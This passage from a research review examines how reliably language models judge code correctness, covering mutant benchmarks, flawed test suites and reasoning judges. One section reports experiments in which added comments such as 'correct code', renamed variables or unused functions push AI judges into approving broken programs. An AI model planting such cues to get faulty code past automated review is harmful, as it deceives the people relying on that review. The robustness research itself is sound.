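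The judges caught most of the mutants, but they also reversed their verdicts on many programs that still worked. The rejection rate for equivalent versions is a rough estimate of how often a judge would reject an altered program that has no fault. In Python, GPT-4-turbo rejected 97 of every 100 mutants and 36 of every 100 equivalent versions. If a general tendency to reject altered programs applied equally to both, it would account for 36 of the 97 rejections, and the other 61 would depend on the fault. By the same reasoning, this tendency would account for less than a quarter of GPT-4-turbo's rejections of Java mutants, but more than half of GPT-3.5-turbo's rejections of Python mutants.

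The equal-suspicion assumption is doubtful, however, because useless code or a renamed variable may look stranger than a mutant with one changed operator. If so, the calculation overstates the role of suspicion in catching mutants.

Some of the changed verdicts may also be unrelated to the alterations. The researchers chose functions that the judges had approved once, and a judge whose verdicts vary would reject some of them on a second reading even if the code were unchanged. In both languages, GPT-4-turbo rejected a larger share of the passing functions in the main experiment than of the equivalent versions here. Judging the unchanged functions again would have shown how much of the effect came from unstable verdicts, but the paper reports no such control.

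It also doesn't report testing the mutants. A random change to a program sometimes leaves its behaviour intact, for example when the change is to a line that never runs. Any such mutant was still correct, so the experiment would have counted a judge's mistake in rejecting it as a success.

### Are injected bugs easier to catch than natural mistakes?

GPT-4-turbo approved at most 12% of the Java mutants, compared with 50% of the Java functions that failed their tests in the main experiment. The two sets of programs were not equally hard to judge, so this gap does not by itself show that injected bugs are much easier to catch. Every mutant came from a function that both judges had already assessed correctly, which favours simple functions with clear descriptions. The failing functions included attempts at problems that no model could solve.

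*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) tested two of the judges from Jin and Chen's paired experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 492 blocks of AI-generated code, where any mistakes were natural. Given the problem descriptions, GPT-4o classified 68.5% of the blocks correctly and Gemini 63.9%. In Jin and Chen's experiment, the two judges' error rates with the direct prompt imply accuracies of about 86% and 83% on the HumanEval pairs. Accuracy was again higher on the pairs, but the prompts differed and so, probably, did the share of correct programs.

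Mahmud made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of bug by using the same designs for both. The programs describe digital circuits in Verilog, a hardware description language, and a simulator determined which were correct. For each of 42 designs, the benchmark has a correct version, a faulty version written by a language model, and a mutant with one changed operator. Twelve judges assessed the programs without running a simulation.

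Across all twelve judges, there were 504 verdicts on each kind of faulty program:

| Kind of fault | Approved | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake made by a language model | 28 of 504 | 5.6% |
| Injected bug | 9 of 504 | 1.8% |

The judges were about three times as likely to approve a natural mistake as an injected one. Ten of the twelve approved natural mistakes more often, one showed no difference, and Gemini 3.8 Flash approved one injected mistake and no natural ones. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for 9 of the 28 approvals of natural mistakes and 4 of the 9 approvals of injected ones, but without it the approval rates still differ, at 4.1% for natural mistakes and 1.1% for injected ones.

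All of these natural mistakes came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models from 2024. Li found that judges approve more of the failing patches from more capable agents, which suggests that the gap could be wider for code from a stronger model. Mahmud's experiment doesn't test this.

One reason an injected bug might be easier to spot is its location. A mutation usually changes one operator or value, so a judge can find it by reading a single line, whereas natural mistakes often involve something missing. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents search whole projects for bugs, compared the bugs the agents found with those the projects' maintainers had fixed. The agents more often found local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison. The maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the public interface, the part of a project that other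 programs use. Mutation tools mostly produce local faults like those the agents found.

An injected bug can also be out of place in the code around it. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes this problem in bugs used to test fuzzers, which look for crashes by feeding a program many unusual inputs. These bugs may use variable names that no person would choose, or move data in ways that don't fit the rest of the program. Some of the broken MBPP programs could have a similar weakness, since Jin and Chen assembled them from a faulty beginning and the end of a correct solution.

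Language models may be especially sensitive to such clashes because they learn what code is likely to come next. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that even the much simpler language models of the time rated buggy code as less probable than other code. A judge could therefore flag an improbable operator without working out what the program does. This would help less with mistakes made by language models, which tend to write code they rate as probable. Relying on probability could also explain why judges reject altered programs that still work.

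Injected bugs can be hard to detect. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) presents BugFarm, a technique for creating such bugs. Its bugs were harder for trained bug-prediction models to find than those from other injection techniques, and human participants also had more trouble labelling them. The difficulty of a paired benchmark therefore depends on how its makers chose the faults.

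### Other differences between the two designs

The type of bug can't explain all of the difference between the paired experiments and the studies of model-written code. In Mahmud's main set of 114 pairs, 97 of the faulty designs were natural mistakes, yet eleven of the twelve judges approved at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 3.5% of them and rejected only 1.8% of the correct ones. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the same model approved about half of the subtly faulty Django patches, even at high effort.

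The two studies used very different code. Mahmud's designs are single modules of 6 to 134 lines with their own specifications, while the Django patches change a large existing project and had already passed that project's ordinary tests.

The instructions may also make judges stricter. Mahmud's prompt warns them not to assume that code is correct just because its syntax is valid, and most of the judges rejected correct designs far more often than they approved faulty ones. GPT-4.1, for instance, approved 2% of the faulty designs and rejected 59% of the correct ones.

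Paired benchmarks could also be easier if judges have already seen the published solutions. HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs have been public for years, so their correct programs may have been in the judges' training data. A judge that had memorized a solution could detect where the broken copy differs from it without checking whether the program meets its specification. It may not have memorized anything as similar to a new program written by a model.

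Mahmud raises the same concern about the 97 designs based on VerilogEval, an older public benchmark. The judges did better on these than on designs from the newer ChipBench, but the ChipBench designs are also longer, so the gap could be due to familiarity, difficulty, or both.

With the direct prompt, the five judges in Jin and Chen's experiment rejected 26% to 57% of the correct HumanEval programs and 35% to 75% of the correct MBPP programs. If memory were the main reason for the judges' success, they should have recognised these published solutions as correct. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can allow more than one interpretation and the published solution follows only one. A fairer test of familiarity would use problems written after the judges' training, with an injected bug and a natural mistake for each.

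## Why judges and tests disagree

The tests are sometimes at fault, but an error rate shows only how often a judge and a test suite disagree, not which of them is wrong. To find the causes, researchers have read the specification, the program and the judge's explanation together, or had a second language model do so.

### What people found in the false approvals

Crupi and colleagues picked 15 false approvals and 15 false rejections at random for each of their eight judges, 240 cases in all. Three of the researchers independently labelled an initial 30 cases with the reasons for each error, then agreed on a common list of reasons. Two people labelled each of the remaining cases and could add new reasons. Two colleagues who had not taken part in the labelling settled the conflicts.

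Three reasons dominated the false approvals:

- **Missed bug (37%).** The judge overlooked wrong behaviour. In one example, the description explicitly asked for a check for null values and the function had none.
- **Missing context (32%).** The function needed a particular object or other piece of code from the project, and the judge had no way of knowing this.
- **Ambiguous requirements (27%).** The description was too vague to settle what the function should do.

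Only the first is clearly the judge's fault, though a developer who relies on the approval gets broken code in every case. Crupi and colleagues don't count the ambiguous cases as real failures by the judge, because a careful human could have made the same decision. Missing context is harder to classify. The judge could not have found the bug. It could have recognised that it lacked information, but the prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No".

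Subtracting the ambiguous 27% from GPT-4-turbo's 50% false approval rate in Java would be a mistake, because the percentages pool all eight judges with equal weight. Only 15 of the 120 false approvals came from GPT-4-turbo, while 45 came from three small models whose verdicts the researchers elsewhere set aside as too unreliable to interpret. The researchers also examined only the judges' errors, so vague descriptions may have been just as common among the failing functions that judges rejected. In that case, vagueness would explain little about why judges approved the others.

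### Missed edge cases and excused bugs

When a task has precise requirements and no hidden context, most disagreements come from the judge's own mistakes. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues gave 14 models 500 such tasks in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026). Each task paired a single C file of up to 400 lines with a property, such as "the program always terminates". The models had to decide whether the property held without running anything. Formal verification tools, which reason about all possible inputs instead of trying a few, had already established the correct answers.

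The models missed 1,069 violations, which correspond to false approvals. A language model sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Missed the edge case that triggers the bug | 44% |
| Noticed the bug but argued that it was harmless | 27% |
| Made a mistake in logic or arithmetic | 19% |
| Confused "for some inputs" with "for all inputs" | 8% |
| Analysed the program only superficially | 1% |

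A model can identify a bug and still approve the code. One program in the set repeatedly subtracts 2 from a whole number until the number reaches zero. If the number starts out odd, it eventually reaches 1. Subtracting 2 again would make it negative, but the variable can't hold negative values, so it wraps round to a very large odd number. The number is therefore always odd, and the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, identified the wrapping but concluded that the number must eventually reach zero.

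Violations were harder to find in longer programs. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 14 models, caught 92% of all violations but only 77.7% of those in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 90% in programs of up to 25 lines to 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200. However, the properties are narrower than functional correctness, because a program can terminate and use memory safely but still return the wrong answer.

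### Reasons for rejecting working code

Crupi and colleagues found different causes for false rejection. The most common was hallucination, at 33% of the errors, where judges criticised statements that weren't in the function or said it lacked something it had. Misreading the code caused 19%. Less often, a judge rejected a function for calling code the judge couldn't see or for being inefficient. In a few cases the judge was right to reject the function, which was wrong but had passed CoderEval's tests.

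Tong and Zhang similarly inspected their own judge's wrong verdicts in *CodeJudge* (2024), pooling both kinds of error. They attributed 52.83% of the wrong verdicts to misreading the code's logic, 26.42% to misreading the task and 20.75% to needless demands for error handling. They report inspecting 600 cases, but 26.42% of 600 is not a whole number. The three percentages fit 53 cases (28, 14 and 11) or a multiple of 53, so they may come from a much smaller sample.

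Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that their five judges gave for rejecting correct programs. Almost half (48.2%) claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In 14.1% the judge added a requirement missing from the description, in 13.2% it alleged a boundary error, such as "<" in place of "≤", and in 11.7% it misread the description. Complaints about speed or style were rare.

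Someone can check a judge's rejection by asking for a specific input and the wrong output it produces, then running the program on that input. This check doesn't work for approvals because they don't identify an input that fails.

### Whether explanations fit the verdict and the fault

Jin and Chen also examined whether the judges' explanations supported their verdicts. GPT-4o labelled each verdict-explanation pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear, without considering whether the code was correct. Jin and Chen counted both contradictory and unclear pairs as inconsistent.

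Some judges often gave inconsistent explanations. On roughly 1,000 MBPP programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 141 inconsistent explanations when the prompt asked for a verdict and an explanation, and 97 when the full prompt also asked for a repair. With the same change in prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's count rose from 60 to 89 and GPT-4o's rose from 10 to 17.

The contradictions also ran in different directions:

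| Judge | Contradictions | Most common direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% rejected the code but described it as correct |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 88% approved the code but described a fault |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 73% approved the code but described a fault |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 72% approved the code but described a fault |

Claude's contradictions were more evenly divided. Both prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a judge could answer "yes" and then describe a fault when explaining why. An approval is worth rechecking if its explanation describes a fault. Jin and Chen don't report how many of these programs were broken, so it is unclear how many false approvals rechecking would catch.

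A second analysis concerned whether judges that rejected a broken program had found the real fault. Each broken program had a label for its type of bug (missing logic, excess logic, or misuse of an operator, variable, value or function) and another for its symptom, such as incorrect output or a crash. GPT-4o compared the judge's explanation with both labels. The explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases but matched the type of bug much less often:

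| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 71% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 75% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52% | 67% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 52% | 42% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 50% | 66% | 58% |

The high scores for symptoms mean little, since "this returns the wrong result" fits most broken programs. The lower scores for bug types may be too harsh. In Jin and Chen's example of a mismatch, a function counts the digits of a number with a loop that should stop at 0 but stops at 12. The judge pointed to this condition and explained that the loop should continue until the number becomes 0, which is enough for a programmer to repair the function. GPT-4o still counted the explanation as wrong because it described the fault as missing logic, whereas the label was "value misuse".

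How often explanations matched the label also depended on the type of bug. They matched for 81% of the programs with missing logic but only 47% of those with a misused operator. For programs with excess logic, 55% of explanations gave a different type of bug.

GPT-4o's role as grader limits these results further. It was one of the five judges, so it graded its own explanations as well as those of the other four. In the second analysis it was also given the correct label, which may have led it to credit a vague explanation with identifying the right fault. Jin and Chen had it record evidence for its grades so that people could audit them, but they report no comparison with human grades.

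Jin and Chen also set out to find which types of bug judges approve most often, but they report bug types only for broken programs that the judges correctly rejected. The best available evidence is indirect. Missed edge cases were the largest group in the study by Bayer and colleagues, and Crupi and colleagues give a missing check as their example of a missed bug. Both suggest that judges have particular trouble noticing when necessary code is missing.

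### Tests that pass wrong code

When a weak test suite passes a wrong program, a judge that rejects the program appears mistaken. Weak tests also hide false approvals, because a judge that approves the program appears correct.

Before their experiment, Crupi and colleagues screened CoderEval for unreliable tests. They first ran each problem's reference solution, which failed for 20 of the 230 Java problems and 39 of the 230 Python problems. They then tried a function with an empty body, which passed the tests for 9 of the remaining Java problems. A function that only returned a fixed value, such as null or 0, passed for another 17 Java problems and 1 Python problem.

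A function that did no work passed the tests for 26 (12%) of the 210 Java problems that had a working reference solution. The researchers removed those 26 problems, but this screening catches only the weakest test suites. A function that does half of its job could still pass. The apparent false rejections confirm this, because some of those functions were wrong even though they passed their tests.

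Real projects have the same problem. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers had language models rewrite changes that people had made to open-source projects, then ran each project's tests. GPT-4o's code passed in 124 cases, the most of the three models. The researchers also traced the code for all 212 changes by hand, using inputs that should trigger the original bug or use the new feature. They concluded that a high pass rate doesn't guarantee correct code, because the test suites often lack the relevant test.

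Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, attribute the weakness of benchmarks such as HumanEval and LiveCodeBench to test suites that are small and repetitive. Such suites miss subtle faults, which a judge is also most likely to overlook. A judge's measured false approval rate may therefore cover mostly the more obvious faults and understate how often it approves wrong code.

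### Tests that fail correct code

An over-strict suite has the opposite effect. It fails a correct program, and a judge that rightly approves the program receives a false approval.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 GitHub issues that Li and Shen and colleagues used in their studies of judges. For each issue, the benchmark takes its tests from the change that people made to the project at the time. A model sees the issue and the code but not the tests. The audit covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked everything they flagged.

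The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the first flaw. The issue is a request for diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that gives its function another name fails as soon as the tests start. A problem from sympy, a mathematics library, illustrates the second flaw. The original change fixed three separate issues, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

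OpenAI says in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. In its detailed account, it describes the flaws slightly more broadly, as being in "test design and/or problem description". OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and did not audit 362 of the 500.

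For research on false approval, the selected problems matter more than the average one, because a false approval requires a program that fails its tests, and failures are most common on the selected problems. Some of the patches counted as false approvals in the studies by Li and by Shen and colleagues may therefore have been correct.

Over-strict tests could also account for part of Li's main finding, that judges approve more of the failing patches from more capable agents. When an over-strict test rejects a weak agent's patch, the patch is probably wrong anyway. A strong agent's rejected patch for the same issue is more likely to be correct. The judge would then approve more of the strong agent's failing patches because more of them are correct, even if its mistakes are no harder to spot than the weak agent's.

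OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that were too weak. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. This is a reason for caution when a model, rather than a person, has inspected the disagreements between judges and tests.

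In its second audit, OpenAI also renamed "wide tests", its category for tests that check behaviour the description leaves out, to "underspecified prompts". The same mismatch can count as a fault in the tests or in the description. It may explain some of the false approvals that Crupi and colleagues attribute to ambiguous requirements.

### How wrong labels inflate the false approval rate

The hypothetical judge from earlier approves 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and 800 of the 1,000 programs in its batch are correct. Suppose the tests fail every wrong program but are so strict that they also fail 80 of the correct ones (10%). The judge approves 72 of those 80, because it approves correct programs at the same 90% rate whether or not they pass the tests.

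| | Accurate tests | Over-strict tests |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that fail | 200 | 280 |
| Failing programs approved | 40 | 40 + 72 = 112 |
| Measured false approval rate | 20% | 40% |
| Programs that pass | 800 | 720 |
| Passing programs rejected | 80 | 72 |
| Measured false rejection rate | 10% | 10% |

The measured false approval rate doubles even though the judge has not changed, and nearly two thirds of the approvals counted as false are correct. The false rejection rate stays at 10%, so it does not reveal the problem.

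In general, if *m* is the share of failing programs that are really correct:

measured false approval rate = (1 − *m*) × true false approval rate + *m* × (1 − true false rejection rate)

Here *m* is 80/280, or about 29%. The effect is much smaller when most programs are wrong. If only 300 of the 1,000 programs were correct and the tests again failed 10% of them, *m* would be 30/730, or about 4%, and the measured rate would be 23%. The same flaw in a test suite therefore distorts the results more as the people or models writing the programs get better. Researchers can estimate *m* by having people check a random sample of the failing programs. Checking only those the judge approved would overestimate *m*, because that group contains most of the mislabelled programs.

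## Comments and names that change the verdict but not the program

Comments and variable names can change a judge's verdicts, even though neither affects what a program does when it runs. Faulty tests change only the judge's measured error rate.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured this effect on human-written programs from the AtCoder Beginner Contest, a programming competition. They took 200 problems in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they randomly picked one accepted submission and one marked "wrong answer", leaving out submissions that crashed, ran too slowly or didn't compile. They then stripped the comments from all 2,000 programs.

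The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Two sizes of CodeLlama also served as judges, but only for Python. They all date from 2023 to early 2025. The prompt told the judge to reason through the code and consider edge cases before answering "correct" or "incorrect".

### Verdicts on the unaltered programs

The verdicts on the unaltered programs show how often these judges approve code containing human mistakes. The table gives the Python results, with Youden's index in the last column.

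| Judge | False approval | False rejection | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 15.3% | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 35.8% | 45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 20.3% | 43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.3% | 57.8% | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 51.0% | 33 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 79.0% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 88.0% | 7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.6% | 5.4% | 6 |

GPT-4o approved about 37% of the wrong contest programs in Python and Java, 42% in C++, 43% in JavaScript and 44% in Go. With 200 wrong programs per language, each figure could be off by about 7 points either way. All five rates are still far above GPT-4o's rates on the broken HumanEval programs in Jin and Chen's paired experiment. The gap may arise because the contest programs contain natural mistakes, but the problems and prompts also differ.

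The three judges at the bottom of the table had very different error rates but were almost equally uninformative. Llama 3.1 8B rejected nearly every program and CodeLlama 7B approved nearly every program.

### Six changes that leave behaviour intact

Moon and colleagues made six altered versions of each program:

- **Self-declared correctness:** the comment "correct code" at the top.
- **Authority:** a comment at the top that credits an expert, chosen from ten.
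- **Reverse authority:** a comment at the top that credits a beginner, also chosen from ten.
- **Misleading task:** two or three comments that misdescribe the code, written by OpenAI's o4-mini.
- **Variable renaming:** random strings of 24 letters in place of the names of variables and function parameters.
- **Illusory complexity:** an extra function, taken from an accepted solution to another problem, that the program never calls.

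The researchers compiled the altered programs to check them. Because o4-mini could have changed the code while adding comments, three of the researchers also inspected those versions by hand.

GPT-4o's results in Python were:

| Change | False approval | False rejection | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% | 48 |
| "Correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% | 43 |
| Renamed variables | 44.6% | 12.7% | 43 |
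| Expert author | 39.2% | 15.4% | 45 |
| Unused function | 32.8% | 22.3% | 45 |
| Beginner author | 29.0% | 20.4% | 51 |
| Misleading comments | 17.5% | 39.5% | 43 |

Adding the comment "correct code" raised the false approval rate by 12 percentage points, so that judges approved about half of the wrong programs. Renaming the variables raised the rate by about 8 points. Misleading comments lowered it by 19 points but raised the false rejection rate by 24.

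### A moved threshold

Every change except the expert comment, which had little effect, raised one of GPT-4o's error rates and lowered the other. This would happen if the changes shifted the threshold for how good a program must look to be approved. A lower threshold lets through more working programs and more broken ones, and a higher one rejects more of both. A judge that had become better at telling working programs from broken ones could make fewer false approvals without making more false rejections.

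GPT-4o's false approval rate ranged from 17.5% to 49%, but Youden's index stayed between 43 and 51. Misleading comments more than halved false approvals, but GPT-4o then rejected 79 of the 200 working programs instead of about 31, so such comments are not a remedy. The longer prompts in Jin and Chen's experiment had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

Youden's index can also change when only the judge's pass mark moves. The "correct code" comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's approval rate from 49% to 83% for working Python programs and from 17% to 42% for broken ones, so its index rose from 33 to 41. The comment contained no information about the program, but the judge had been so strict that more leniency improved its index. CodeLlama 34B was already lenient, and with the same comment it approved every working program and 98% of the broken ones.

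Some changes made judges worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Renaming lowered Gemini's index in Python from 43 to 36 and Claude's in C++ from 45 to 36. Misleading comments lowered Llama 3.1 70B's index in Python from 33 to 18. In Java, misleading comments raised Gemini's false rejection rate by 19 points without reducing its false approvals.

Moon and colleagues altered both working and broken programs, so verdicts could change in either direction. In the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, which used equivalent versions of approved functions, verdicts could change only from approval to rejection.

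### What the judges wrote

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find how many power strips it takes to turn one socket into a given number of sockets. The program is wrong because it sometimes prints 0 when the answer is 1. The judge found this fault in the unaltered version and rejected the program. With the comment "correct code" at the top, the judge again wrote that the output should be 1 but approved the program. With random variable names, it described the output of 0 as correct.

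According to Moon and colleagues, the comment led the judge to give a verdict that didn't follow from its sound reasoning, while the new names led it to reason incorrectly.

Another example is a correct program that calculates how long a group needs to travel between six cities, using a formula that ends in "− 1 + 5". The judge accepted the formula in the unaltered program. When the program had misleading comments, the judge rejected the formula and proposed one ending in "+ 4", which equals − 1 + 5.

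All three comments in this second example misdescribe the program and also claim that it contains an error. The judge repeated one of these claims in its reasoning. Some of the large effect of misleading comments may therefore come from claims of error rather than from confusion about the task.

The comments about authors have a similar problem. Those that credit an expert also say that the code is correct, and those that credit a beginner also warn that it may be faulty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the author's status from that of the claim about the code. It is also unclear why the expert comments, despite their explicit guarantees, had much less effect than the words "correct code".

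### Longer names and more unused code

Moon and colleagues ran their follow-up experiments only on Python, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. They first replaced variable names with random strings of 1, 2, 8, 12, 16, 24 or 48 characters. One-character names made Gemini stricter, but longer names made it more lenient towards both working and broken programs, and this effect grew with length.

The paper suggests that the judge may associate long names with sophisticated code. But longer names also lengthen the program, and language models often favour longer text. The long names in the experiment were all random, and descriptive ones would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of meaninglessness.

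A single unused function had no consistent effect across the judges. It made GPT-4o stricter in Python and Gemini more lenient. Adding more functions made Gemini much more lenient:

| Unused functions | False approval | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 55.1% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 53.4% | 10.7% |

Adding eight unused functions made the programs five to six times as long as the originals, and Gemini approved more than half of the broken ones. Its Youden's index fell from 43 to 36, so the extra code also made it somewhat worse at telling correct programs from broken ones. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

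### Asking the judge to write tests first

A judge that works through specific inputs might pay less attention to comments and names. To test this, Moon and colleagues had Gemini write at least three test cases per task, each with an input and an expected output. They then gave Gemini the task, the program and these test cases, and asked it to predict, without running the tests, whether the program would pass.

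Each cell shows the false approval rate before the slash and the false rejection rate after it, in percent.

| Change | Ordinary prompt | Tests first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 / 20.3 | 30.3 / 36.2 |
| "Correct code" | 48.2 / 11.9 | 37.0 / 28.1 |
| Renamed variables | 48.2 / 15.7 | 37.7 / 30.5 |
| Unused function | 43.2 / 18.4 | 35.4 / 32.2 |
| Misleading comments | 23.5 / 31.2 | 26.8 / 39.5 |

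Writing tests reduced the effects but didn't remove them. The "correct code" comment raised false approval by about 7 points instead of 12, and misleading comments lowered it by about 3 instead of 13. Averaged over all six changes, the shift in false approval fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, while the shift in false rejection fell only from 5.2 to 4.2.

The prompt also made Gemini a worse judge of the unaltered programs. It rejected 36% of the correct ones, up from 20%, and its Youden's index fell from 43 to 34. Gemini may have written some wrong expected outputs and then rejected correct programs for not matching them, though the paper doesn't report how many of the test cases were right.

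Removing comments before judging is a simpler safeguard against four of the six changes, though it wouldn't help with renamed variables or unused functions. Moon and colleagues had stripped the comments from the baseline programs, so the baseline already shows the result of doing this.

### Newer judges

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with judges released in 2026. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Solver to System*, where they tested judges on 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow. Each program had a valid version and one with an injected fault, such as a reversed sign. In some copies, they replaced the comments with those from a simulation of a different kind of process. In others, they removed the comments and gave the variables meaningless names such as "foobar1".

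The judges first read the code and could then run it. With thinking mode off, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) accepted only 25% of the valid programs with wrong comments, even after running them. Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) was robust to both changes. Berman and colleagues caution that the two models differ in other ways, so better reasoning may not be the cause. None of the code comments in this test claimed that the code was correct, so the result doesn't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash would wrongly approve code containing the comment that most increased false approval in the earlier experiment.

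Other recent models remain sensitive to names when they reason about code. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 99% on CruxEval, a benchmark that tests whether models understand what short programs do, but only about 76% after the researchers renamed the variables. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5.2's original score and was more robust to the renaming. Neither model was acting as a judge, so these scores don't directly measure false approval.

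*Bias in the Loop* studied judges that chose the better of two answers, and examined cues in the prompt instead of the code. Accuracy rose when a cue favoured the correct answer and fell when it favoured the wrong one. A GPT-based judge's accuracy in assessing generated tests fell from 77% to 63% after the researchers added distracting material to the prompt.

The contest programs are also much simpler than most code under review. They are short, each has a complete problem statement, and the added comments are single lines. A change to a real project may come with a long explanation from the person or model that wrote it. Shen and colleagues withheld such explanations from the Claude models that reviewed their Django patches, and plan to study separately how a note from the patch's author affects the verdict.

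## Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

Researchers use the word "reasoning" for three things. An ordinary model can follow an instruction to think step by step, writing a short analysis before its verdict. A judge can also explain its verdict afterwards. Or the judge can be a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought, often thousands of words, in which it tries ideas and checks them before it answers.

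An explanation can't affect a verdict that the judge has already given, as in the longer prompts that Jin and Chen tested. Only step-by-step instructions and reasoning models, which put the reasoning before the verdict, could improve it.

Step-by-step instructions have brought small gains at best. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, such instructions raised GPT-4-turbo's kappa by only 0.04 in Java and 0.03 in Python. Even mentioning reasoning in a prompt can distort the result. In *Bias in the Loop*, a chain-of-thought cue moved two open Qwen-based judges towards whichever program the cue favoured, correct or not. Some models also write at length without reaching a verdict. A general-purpose Qwen model answered in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, compared with about 99% for a small Qwen model specialised in code. The general-purpose model often failed because it kept writing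 until it ran out of space.

### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, compared 17 reasoning models with 9 other judges, all from 2025 or earlier. Each judge chose between a good response and a bad one, without running either. There were 5,352 such pairs, built from 1,055 LiveCodeBench contest problems and divided into three tasks:

- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** The judge sees a problem and two programs. One passes every test and the other fails at least one.
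- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** The judge also sees a faulty program with its error message, and chooses between two attempts to fix it.
- **Test generation (840 pairs).** The judge sees two test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and chooses the one whose output is right.

Strong models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the responses because their mistakes tend to be subtle. The researchers dropped any problem on which a model's attempts were all correct or all wrong. Every judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and could not declare a tie, so guessing would score 50%.

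The table gives the accuracy of 11 of the 26 judges, in percent.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Code generation | Repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 66.3 | 70.9 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
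| RM-R1-32B | Yes, trained as a judge | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | No, trained as a judge | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | No, trained as a judge | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 53.2 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 54.8 |

Every reasoning model had a higher average than every non-reasoning judge. The weakest reasoning model, RM-R1-32B, averaged 62.6%, and the best non-reasoning judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 59.1%. In the ACL version of *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) single out Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model that outperformed much larger models, of up to 70 billion parameters, that did not use long reasoning. These included Self-Taught and Skywork-Critic, which were trained specifically to judge. Qwen3-8B's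 lead came from code generation and repair. On test generation it was barely better than guessing, and two specialised judges, AceCodeRM-7B and AceCodeRM-32B, did better, at 59.2% and 56.6%.

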